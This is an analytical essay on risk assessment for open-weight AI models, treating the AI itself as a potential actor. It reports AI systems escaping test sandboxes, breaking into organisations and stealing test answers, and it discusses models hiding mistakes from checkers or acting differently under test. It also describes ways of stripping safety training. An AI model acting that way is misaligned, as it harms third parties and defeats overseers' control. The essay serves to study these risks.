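# Open-weight models as AI actors: what to assume when anyone can run them

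## What changes when the weights can be downloaded

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires during training, and they determine its output for a given input. People often call these models "open source", but most of their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. These limits hardly affect who controls a running copy, because the weights are enough to run the model.

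The developer is the organisation that trains a model and publishes its weights. The operator, called the "deployer" in much of the literature, is whoever runs a copy. With a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights private and customers send requests over the internet. The operator of an open-weight model can run it without the developer's involvement, and so decides what hardware the copy runs on, which tools and accounts it can reach, what it may do without asking, and whether anyone checks what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

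### Running a model

Weights are files, and the main obstacle to running them is memory. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes. Operators can round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which halves or quarters the size but loses some accuracy. A model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, 27 at 8 bits and 13.5 at 4 bits, plus room for the text it is working on. *Qwen3.6-27B*, a setup guide from the project behind vLLM, a popular program for serving models, covers an Alibaba model of this size. According to the guide, the 4-bit version runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, as much as a high-end gaming card has, and the 8-bit version needs a single 40-gigabyte card.

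Large models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, has about 743 billion parameters. According to vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, the 8-bit version fits on one server with eight data-centre cards of 141 gigabytes each (1,128 in all), while the 16-bit version, at nearly 1,500 gigabytes, needs several machines. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) put the price of one such card at roughly $32,000 in early 2025, so eight cost about $256,000, not including the server.

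Few hobbyists will spend that much on a server. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI itself wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, predicts that this cost will concentrate misuse of the largest open models among well-resourced actors. The argument is weaker for operators who don't buy the hardware, because they can rent the same server by the hour from a cloud company or pay a hosting company that already runs the model and sells access to it.

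A model by itself takes in text and puts out text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that lets it run commands and use tools. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. When the output contains a request in the agreed format, such as to run a command or open a web page, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it. vLLM's launch commands for both models include an option for tool requests, which the operator can leave out. The operator can also choose, usually through a setting in the harness, whether a person must approve each command before it runs.

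Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, grade a system's freedom to act on a five-level scale. A system at level 0 only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming, and at level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3 it works for long periods with delegated authority over outside actions. At level 4 it can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. The weights alone don't determine the level, because the same model can be at level 1 in one harness and level 3 in another.

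### When the AI is the actor

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps and with what means. In most threat models for open weights, a person wants to build a weapon or break into a network, and the model helps. In the threat models discussed here, the AI system takes the harmful steps itself. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of software bugs might copy passwords it came across and open accounts nobody asked for. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

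Security analysts describe human attackers by their means as well as their intent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, uses six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Zhang wants developers of open-weight models to write these down before testing, because a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attacker it represents. Medical researchers similarly register an analysis plan before a trial.

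Zhang's subject is human misuse, but the list also applies to an AI actor if its items are grouped by where they come from. An AI system's skill and knowledge come mostly with the weights. The operator initially supplies its infrastructure, money, time and "staff" (further copies running in parallel). A model that runs for one evening on one graphics card, with no accounts, can do little with its skills. With a rack of servers, a payment card and three months, the same model is no more skilled but poses a very different threat.

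An AI system's starting position is the hardware, tools, accounts and permissions it has when it begins to act, and the oversight it is under. Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse. An affordance is a resource or access that lets the system affect the world, such as a terminal, an internet connection or an email account. A permission is an authorisation to take a kind of action without asking a person first. An agent that can draft emails but needs a person to approve each one before it is sent has the affordance but not the permission.

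The analogy with human attackers fails on how they get their tools. A human attacker collects tools to carry out a plan, while an AI system is usually given them by someone who wants ordinary work done and hasn't considered how they could be used in an attack. A system with money and an account can then buy more tools.

### Control by control

Suppose a company offers a model through its own service and also publishes the weights. For each control, the table compares the hosted version with a downloaded copy running on a machine the operator owns and on one rented from a cloud company.

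| Control | Developer's own service | Copy on the operator's machine | Copy on a rented machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Developer runs them | Operator's choice | Operator's choice |
| Logs | Developer can keep the full text | Only what the operator keeps | Operator's logs, plus the cloud company's billing and network records |
| Rate limits | Developer sets them | Only the speed of the hardware | The size of the rental |
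| Updates | Developer changes the model for everyone | Operator installs them or doesn't | Operator installs them or doesn't |
| Account bans | Developer can cut off a customer | No account to ban | Cloud company can close the account |
| Shutdown | Developer can stop serving the model | Operator can switch off the machine | Operator or cloud company can |

The developer appears only in the first column of the table. Toh and Jain say the developer loses each control "with respect to that copy", and the qualification is right because the developer can still ban customers from its own service while downloaded copies run elsewhere. Most of the controls pass to the operator, who can filter, log, limit and switch off the model as well as the developer could, given the skill and the inclination. But the developer can no longer push a fix to every user, and when the model runs on a privately owned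 machine, no outside party can stop it by closing the operator's account.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, whoever runs it decides whether to use filters. A developer can publish filtering software with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with the model can easily switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges this but still recommends releasing such tools, because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and save conscientious operators from building their own. The protection against accidents is the most relevant to AI actors, since an operator who never changes the defaults gets whatever protection they provide.

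The cloud company has some control, since it typically knows who pays and can stop the machine, but it may not see anything the model reads or writes. A company that runs the model itself and sells access has much closer to the control the developer had before releasing the weights. It handles every request, so it can filter, log, limit and ban. But it can do this only for its own customers, and they can switch to another host or download the weights themselves.

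The table has no row for tools and permissions because the operator can set them in every column. A customer of a closed model can connect it to a terminal on a laptop and approve every action in advance, and the developer may have little idea what the laptop is for. Tse and colleagues grant that closed providers have a narrow view of downstream use. So a download does not by itself give the model more tools, but it does remove a second party that handles every request and could refuse the next one. It may also leave the weights in a folder that the agent can read and copy, whereas a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, out of reach of the customer's terminal. This matters for self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of a model on another machine without human help.

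### Why nobody can take it back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in this way.

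On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disagreed with the order but complied, and moved to disable both models for all customers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the cutoff was so broad because Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Control over hosted models can be crude, but it works within hours. If the weights had been published, neither the company nor the government could have cut off access.

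Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people get their models, can take a model down. This keeps it from many casual users and slows its spread, but it doesn't remove copies already on private disks. Anyone with a copy can share it again, perhaps modified and under another name. The UK AI Security Institute suggests the gentler remedy of releasing a safer replacement to make the bad model obsolete. That might draw away operators who want a good tool, but it won't affect those who like the old model for its faults or have forgotten that it is still running.

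Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. This makes threats from the AI itself harder to address. Suppose researchers find, six months after release, that a model tends to hide its mistakes from whoever checks its work. The developer of a hosted model can retrain it and replace it everywhere. With open weights, the flaw stays in each copy until that copy's operator hears about it and acts, and products built on the model have the flaw too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the ability to get around monitoring systems among the flaws that downstream developers can inherit this way.

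### One model, three operators

Suppose three people download Qwen3.6-27B on the same afternoon.

A hospital uses the first to help write up medical notes, and chose open weights so that patient records never leave the building. The model runs on a server with no internet connection. Its harness offers two tools, one that opens the current patient's record and one that saves a draft. A clinician signs every note, and the hospital keeps full logs. This is roughly level 1 on Toh and Jain's scale. If the model had some harmful tendency, it could affect only the wording of draft notes. A wrong dose in a note can still kill, and people who check automated work tend to trust it more than they should. But the harm would stay in one building and leave a record.

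The second is a hobbyist with a gaming PC. The harness gives the agent a terminal and a browser already logged in to email, a shopping site and an account for publishing code. After an evening of clicking "approve", the hobbyist gets impatient, sets approval to automatic and goes to bed. The agent is now running at level 3, and nobody will read the transcript. The hobbyist means no harm, but if the agent did something bad overnight, the first sign might be a bill or a puzzled message from a stranger.

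The third operator wants to do damage. They strip out the safety training, which costs little, rent several servers under a false name, and supply stolen passwords and a means of payment. They then tell the system to break into company networks and to move elsewhere if a server goes down. This is level 4. This copy may be better supervised than the hobbyist's, because the attacker reads the logs and fixes whatever goes wrong, while nobody reviews what the hobbyist's copy does. But supervision protects other people only if the supervisor would want to stop the harm. In this case, only the cloud company might want to stop it, and only if it notices.

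The hospital's, hobbyist's and attacker's copies all started from identical files, so a test of those files before release would have given the same result for all three. A bad disposition could cause limited damage in the hospital's copy and much more in the hobbyist's. The attacker's copy could cause damage even without a bad disposition, because the attacker supplies the aim.

The assessor has to reach a verdict before release, when none of these deployments exists, and nobody will provide a list of them afterwards, so the assessor must choose which one to assume. An assessor who assumes the hospital may pass a model that is safe only under a clinician's supervision and without a network. One who assumes the attacker will judge the model as if it had servers, money and stolen passwords, which most operators will never give it, and may pass no capable model at all. The hobbyist falls somewhere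 in between, but it is hard to predict how many hobbyists there will be or how much they will leave switched on.

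## The case for assuming the most permissive deployment

An assessor who cannot know which operators will run a model can plan for the most dangerous of them. Under the worst-case affordance assumption, a risk assessment should suppose that the model gets the most permissive starting position an operator could give it. That means powerful hardware, many tools, advance approval for every action and nobody watching. Most people who argue this way worry about human misuse, but their premises also apply when the AI itself takes the harmful steps.

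### Why the worst operator matters

A company that hosts its own model can give customers access gradually. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open models, describes starting with a small group of users, then widening to monitored access for everyone and possibly ending with open weights. The company can delay each stage because of what it learned in the previous one. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer admit users in stages, because hospitals, hobbyists and attackers can all download them on the same day.

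When anyone can run a model, even rare kinds of operators matter. gpt-oss-120b is downloaded three million times a month. If one download in 100,000 led to an agent with money, a terminal and no supervision, there would be 30 new agents like this each month, and an assessment of the typical operator would miss all of them. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and many downloads are repeats or automated.

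The developer can't stop particular people from using the model either. Casper and colleagues list identity checks among the tools that developers of closed models can use. These checks would do little about careless operators anyway, because a hobbyist who leaves a model running overnight with automatic approvals would pass them.

Release also can't be undone, so a pre-release assessment has to hold for as long as anyone keeps the files. The weights don't change, but harnesses improve and hardware gets cheaper, so an operator two years from now will probably be able to do more with the same model than anyone can today.

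*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, applies this reasoning to AI models as actors. It argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one would very likely fit on a computing cluster nobody monitors. If anyone released its weights, stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible. A model that could also obtain its own computing power, copy its weights and adapt to shutdown attempts would be even harder to stop. The paper adds that some systems with these abilities might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

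If developers can't choose who runs the model or correct a mistake after release, the assessment has to cover the most dangerous use anyone could make of the weights.

### Removing the safety training

Operators can change the model as well as its surroundings. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but what the model learns is stored in its weights, which anyone with a copy can alter. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Thinking Machines Lab also cites research showing that an operator can remove refusals by deleting a single direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

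The most direct public argument from these facts is *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a late-2025 talk by Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT. Casper invited the audience to search Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated", two labels for models without safeguards, and the search turned up about 7,000 models. Researchers have tried to make safety training resist fine-tuning, but Casper says the best methods applied after a model's main training withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. A step is one small update to the weights, so overcoming these methods takes an attacker very little work.

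The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but those who lack the skill can download a version that somebody else has already altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that operators can also bring out harmful behaviour by accident when they fine-tune a model for harmless purposes.

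Operators hardly need to alter some open models to get past their safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The study is by Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.AI. Stronger safeguards would make this harder but would not rule it out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says in its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 that operators who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

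The most promising defence is to leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper says that removing dangerous biology made models about ten times more resistant to tampering than earlier methods did. But Casper and colleagues report that such filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for simple tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. Filtering therefore looks less promising against threats from the AI itself. Hiding a mistake from an overseer takes no specialist knowledge that a developer could filter out, and the skills an agent needs to break out of a server overlap heavily with those it needs to maintain one.

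### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied the worst-case approach before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as attackers and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

Their imagined adversary has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars, and can collect specialist data. It can do substantial further training on gpt-oss but lacks the expertise and compute to build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. They used the same in-house system that trains OpenAI's own reasoning models.

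First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to near 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. Then they trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

The biology version learned to use a web browser as it worked and trained on specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. It improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged that model below "High", the level at which its internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, require stronger safeguards. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological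 threats.

Training the cybersecurity version on 264 hacking puzzles, with a terminal and a browser, barely helped. Its gains on professional-level puzzles were within the margin of error, and in five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero without hints. The model mostly failed because it misjudged how long commands would take, made errors in its tool requests and gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking.

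The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open models already available to download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them came close to gpt-oss. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because nobody fine-tuned the rival models for harm, so they probably looked safer than they were. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the company released the weights.

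Wallace and colleagues also warn about relying on such comparisons. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single release adding much risk. They therefore recommend weighing absolute risk alongside marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

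OpenAI invited outside experts to criticise the method, including the evaluation organisation METR, which made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine. According to METR (2025), the company limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It later told METR that it had fixed its biology thresholds in advance, but did not disclose them. Özcan and colleagues object that the decision rested on internal rules and a moving comparison, without external oversight. The outside review partly answers this objection, but reviewers can't tell how close a model came to thresholds they haven't seen.

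### What the test left out

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (the ability to do AI research and engineering). Wallace and colleagues maximised gpt-oss's capabilities only in biology and cyber. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to the High level and further fine-tuning was unlikely to raise its agentic capabilities much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of the ordinary model's self-improvement capability, which involved fixing software bugs, reproducing OpenAI engineers' code changes and replicating research papers. OpenAI did not repeat these tests on a version trained to do as well as possible on them.

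The omission was reasonable for that model because it had already been trained extensively on agentic work, and the cyber experiment suggests that a little more training would not have fixed its poor time management. But the researchers acknowledge that they used simple harnesses, and that more elaborate ones, which track progress and pass work to sub-agents, had improved results elsewhere. An operator can get such gains without changing the weights.

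The reason for the omission has also become less convincing. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, about a year later, could build complete cyber exploits on its own. A developer releasing a model like that cannot assume it is too disorganised to do much unattended.

Of OpenAI's three categories, self-improvement is the closest to a threat from the AI itself, but it covers only part of that threat. An agent could copy itself to another server or mislead its operator without doing any AI research. To apply the method to the whole threat, an assessor would have to vary the whole starting position. The table compares the gpt-oss cyber tests with what that assessor would need.

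| Part of the set-up | gpt-oss cyber tests | Tests of an AI as the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Original, refusals removed, trained on hacking puzzles | Also versions trained for long, independent work |
| Tools | Terminal and filtered browser | Also accounts, money, cloud access and further agents |
| Permissions | Commands inside a test environment | From approval of each action to approval of everything |
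| Run time | Repeated attempts at short tasks | From one evening to months, with memory between sessions |
| Oversight | Not a variable | From live review to logs nobody opens |
| Task | Break into the target | Ordinary work as well as harmful orders |

Run time matters because persistence can make up for a lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. They thought well-resourced attackers might manage this on a private copy of the target software, but that needing so many tries would deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. An agent left running unsupervised for a week could make the attempts, though the target's owner might still notice them.

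Testing every combination of settings would be a lot of work, since six settings with three levels each give 729 set-ups. The assessor can instead start with the worst case, in which every setting is at its most permissive. If the model does no serious harm there, the assessor can skip most of the rest. If it does, the assessor can restrict one setting at a time and see when the harm stops. This would also show operators which restriction matters most.

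The shortcut assumes that more freedom never makes a system less dangerous, which is only roughly true. The gpt-oss cyber version had a browser but didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. A bigger problem is that malicious fine-tuning changes the tendencies that an assessor of AI actors wants to measure. Testing the altered model shows what the weights can do once somebody has made them compliant, but not whether the original model would take a password nobody offered it. An assessor therefore needs to test the altered weights for capability and the original weights for propensity. The propensity test should use dull everyday tasks as well as obvious temptations.

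Oversight is the hardest setting to vary because researchers watch every test. They can tell a model that nobody is reading its logs, but if it recognises the test, it may behave differently than it would when running unmonitored on a hobbyist's computer.

No 2026 release assessment appears to have done all this. The closest is the assessment of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July. The company commissioned outside tests in four areas, including one by the evaluation firm Apollo Research on scheming, sabotage and whether the model recognises that it is being tested. It also made versions with refusals suppressed, but its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions them only for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For loss of control, the card says the company assessed agentic capability, strategic deception and sabotage potential,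 and found the model "materially below frontier capabilities".

That is more than OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and it is somewhat reassuring. But "below frontier" compares the model with other models, most of which their developers monitor. A model well below the frontier can still do damage if it has a payment card and nobody is watching. The model card doesn't describe any test that varied permissions, run time or oversight.

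The same division appears in research agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses open-weight models in terms of misuse, and recommends worst-case testing that includes deliberately retraining them for harm. It covers capabilities and tendencies that could undermine human control under a separate heading. An assessor of open-weight AI actors needs to combine the two.

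### What follows for release

People who accept these premises don't necessarily want to stop open releases. Casper says it is hard to overstate the benefits of open weights, which spread power more widely and make much safety research possible. He concludes that anyone who wants a realistic assessment must give testers the model's parameters and let them tamper with it. Tse and colleagues likewise call testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before release.

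Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar position in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. US officials were then reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replies that Anthropic has never advocated one, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he considers open weights potentially riskier than closed ones because developers can do little to safeguard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. The risks he names are cyber attacks, biological attacks and "serious alignment problems".

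He proposes mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks. He says the testing would have to include China to be effective. Whether open models are more dangerous should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

The statement doesn't specify what set-up the tests should assume, and the result could depend heavily on that. A model might pass an alignment test in which a clinician approves every action, but fail the same test with approvals switched off. Amodei also argues that a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse or alignment problems, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. This argument is persuasive for misuse but weaker for alignment problems, because a legitimate business can leave a misaligned agent running unattended for days.

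### How bad is the worst case?

Taken literally, the worst case means unlimited money, servers, time and human helpers. With those, any capable model could probably contribute to something terrible. Every such model would fail a test based on this assumption, so the test couldn't distinguish a dangerous release from a fairly safe one, and developers would have little reason to run it.

Defenders of the approach can reply that an assessor should state what resources the worst case includes. In its model card, OpenAI describes testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Wallace and colleagues' limit makes sense because an adversary able to build an equally good model from scratch would gain little from the release. Their ceiling is still generous. According to the model card, the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips,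 which at an assumed $2 an hour would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The imagined attacker differs from OpenAI less in the budget for a final run than in the expertise, data and failed experiments behind it.

An assessor can use Zhang's six attributes of an attacker to write such limits down, then report how the danger grows as the limits rise. Thinking Machines Lab asks for this kind of research in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, on how far safeguards degrade as an attacker's time, data or optimisation effort increases. For an AI actor, the equivalent would be a result such as "no serious harm with $100 and one night, but some with $10,000 and a month". A regulator could argue about where to draw the line on that scale, which is more useful than arguing about whether the worst case is realistic.

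One weakness of stated limits with open weights is that modifications accumulate. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out cases such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the result. The next operator would get that work for free, so limiting what each operator can spend doesn't limit what successive operators can build together.

The other weakness applies only to AI actors. A fine-tuning run stops when its budget runs out, but an agent may be able to earn, borrow or steal more money. If it can, an assessor who caps its starting resources at $100 and one server has not capped what it will have a month later.

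## The case that open release adds little to the risk of losing control

Worst-case tests measure how dangerous a model could become if misused, but not how much of that danger comes from publishing its weights. If an operator could build the same agent from a closed model or an already released open one, withholding the new model's weights would do little to reduce the risk.

People who think open release adds little to the risk of losing control make three arguments. The first is that an assessor should count only the risk a release adds beyond the risk from what is already available. The second is that nobody has shown that open release makes loss of control more likely. The third is that problems will appear first in the leading laboratories' closed models, early enough for others to react. These arguments often appear together, but they rest on different facts, so one could be wrong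 even if the others are right.

### Counting only what a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave marginal risk its usual definition, which is how far open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies", such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly made this comparison. For example, researchers might show that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen, but not check whether a search engine would too.

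*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists six steps in a method for assessing the risk that a release adds. An assessor specifies the threat, then estimates the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The assessor then gathers evidence of the added risk, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

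Their definition covers only intentional misuse, so their findings don't settle anything about AI systems that cause harm themselves, but the same steps can be applied to those systems. Without open models, the hobbyist running an agent overnight could connect a closed model to the same harness and email account. The shop's fraud checks and the bank's spending limits would work equally well against either model. Open release adds only the harm that the closed provider would have prevented. If the provider would have noticed nothing odd overnight, that added harm is small, apart from the chance that the agent copies its own weights. It is larger in the attacker's case, because a closed provider might have closed the account.

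The US government adopted the same approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advising the president on open weights. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with published weights than without them, and greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller AI models. The risk must also come from future releases, beyond what models people can already download pose, because no policy can recall those models.

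The NTIA report gives little attention to loss of control. It defines the models it covers to include those that could evade human control through deception, but its public safety chapter analyses only cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

NTIA also warned against concluding that releasing an unsafe model is wise because equally unsafe ones already exist, a common misreading of marginal risk. The marginal-risk approach is meant to stop regulators from treating open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives.

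Another difficulty is that the baseline rises with every release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Z.AI's GLM-4.6 scored 141.4 on this index in September 2025, followed by GLM-4.7 at 144.6 in December, GLM-5 at 146.6 in February and GLM-5.1 at 149.9 in April. Each model's margin of error overlaps with its predecessor's, so an assessor who compared only successive releases might have found three times in a row that little had changed. But the margins of the first and last models don't overlap, and the total rise of about 8.6 points is slightly more than the average gap between the best open and closed models.

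The index measures capability, not danger, but risk can accumulate in the same way. OpenAI's researchers raised this concern when they tested gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also accept it, and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release. An assessor could also keep the baseline fixed for a year or two and compare each new model with what people could download at the start of that period.

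Comparisons of capability can also miss a fall in price. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the cost of hacking tasks that two models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, cost $0.28. An operator could run more than 40 open agents on such tasks for the price of one closed agent. The open model adds no new ability on these tasks, but its lower price could lead to many more agents that nobody has time to supervise.

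### No evidence of an effect

In their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They promise to add the risk if such evidence appears.

The open-weight framework tells developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses the loss-of-control limits set in a companion framework for advanced AI in general. But it doesn't treat openness as something that increases the risk. This has practical appeal, because a developer can measure how much hostile fine-tuning improves a model's ability to help with a weapon, but has no comparable experiment for how publishing weights affects human control.

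The lack of evidence that open release raises the risk of losing control matters more if someone would probably have noticed the effect. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% estimate that open release raises the risk. If there was a 90% chance that somebody would have noticed such an effect by now, the lack of reports should lower the estimate to about 9%. If the chance was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

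Open-weight models look closer to the 10% case. Tse and colleagues themselves list developers' loss of visibility as a risk, and say that methods for monitoring models after release are underdeveloped. Measuring the effect directly would require counting how often agents take harmful actions nobody asked for, per thousand hours of use, in both downloaded and hosted copies. A laboratory test in which an open model such as GLM-5.2 copied itself to another machine would show that it can do so, but not whether downloaded copies take harmful actions more often than hosted ones.

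Even without measurements, there are also reasons to expect open release to have an effect. The framework's own list of accident risks includes weakened safety training, inherited flaws, and fixes that operators never install. All of these could make loss of control more likely.

Openness could also reduce the risk. Kapoor and colleagues stress that outside researchers need weights for several kinds of safety research, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that wide scrutiny should make open models safer against unintentional harm, including self-replication. The overall effect could therefore go either way, and an assessor has no good reason to assume it is zero. NTIA faced a similar lack of evidence and took a more useful approach, advising the government to keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones, with a warning sign, a threshold and possible responses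 for each.

Most parties to this dispute have money at stake. Z.AI publishes open models and supplied three of the framework's eight contributors. The framework leaves out loss of control, which spares Z.AI tests that could embarrass it. Kapoor's co-authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI, though most worked at universities. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, shared a letter supporting open weights that more than 50 companies had signed.

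The closed laboratories have the opposite interest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### Trouble in the laboratories first

The third argument is that the best closed models will stay well ahead of the open ones, so any loss of control would appear first inside a leading laboratory, and the world would have time to deal with open models before they caught up. This argument is common among researchers who study how to keep control of AI systems. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 forum post, criticises it. In August 2024 the post's author spent a week at Constellation, a research centre, and asked several of these researchers why they concentrated on models inside the leading laboratories.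 The most common answer was that closed models would keep their lead. According to the post, this view assumes that developers would then stop publishing weights, or that governments would make them stop.

One commenter, who works on control techniques for AI developers, gave another reason to focus on the laboratories. If the most powerful developers have their AI systems under control, they can use them to defend against uncontrolled systems elsewhere and compete with those systems for resources. Another commenter pointed out that open weights don't supply the computing power to run many copies, which would limit weaker groups.

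Events in July 2026 gave this argument some support. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its own models, one of them not yet public, with their safeguards removed. Without being told to, the models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organisations. In every case the laboratory was running its own models, and none was a downloaded copy.

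The damage appears to have been limited, and some observers doubted how much the OpenAI case showed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that such a disclosure helps a company that needs to raise money, because investors take danger as a sign that its models are powerful. It also helps the makers of open models, who can point out that the trouble came from their closed rivals.

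The incidents don't show that downloaded models behave any better. Laboratories have the strongest models and keep records they can search afterwards. A hobbyist whose agent did something similar on a smaller scale might never find out.

### How long the lead is

The laboratories can serve as an early warning only if their lead over open models is long enough to act in. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lead by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open model. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows every day until a better open model arrives. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

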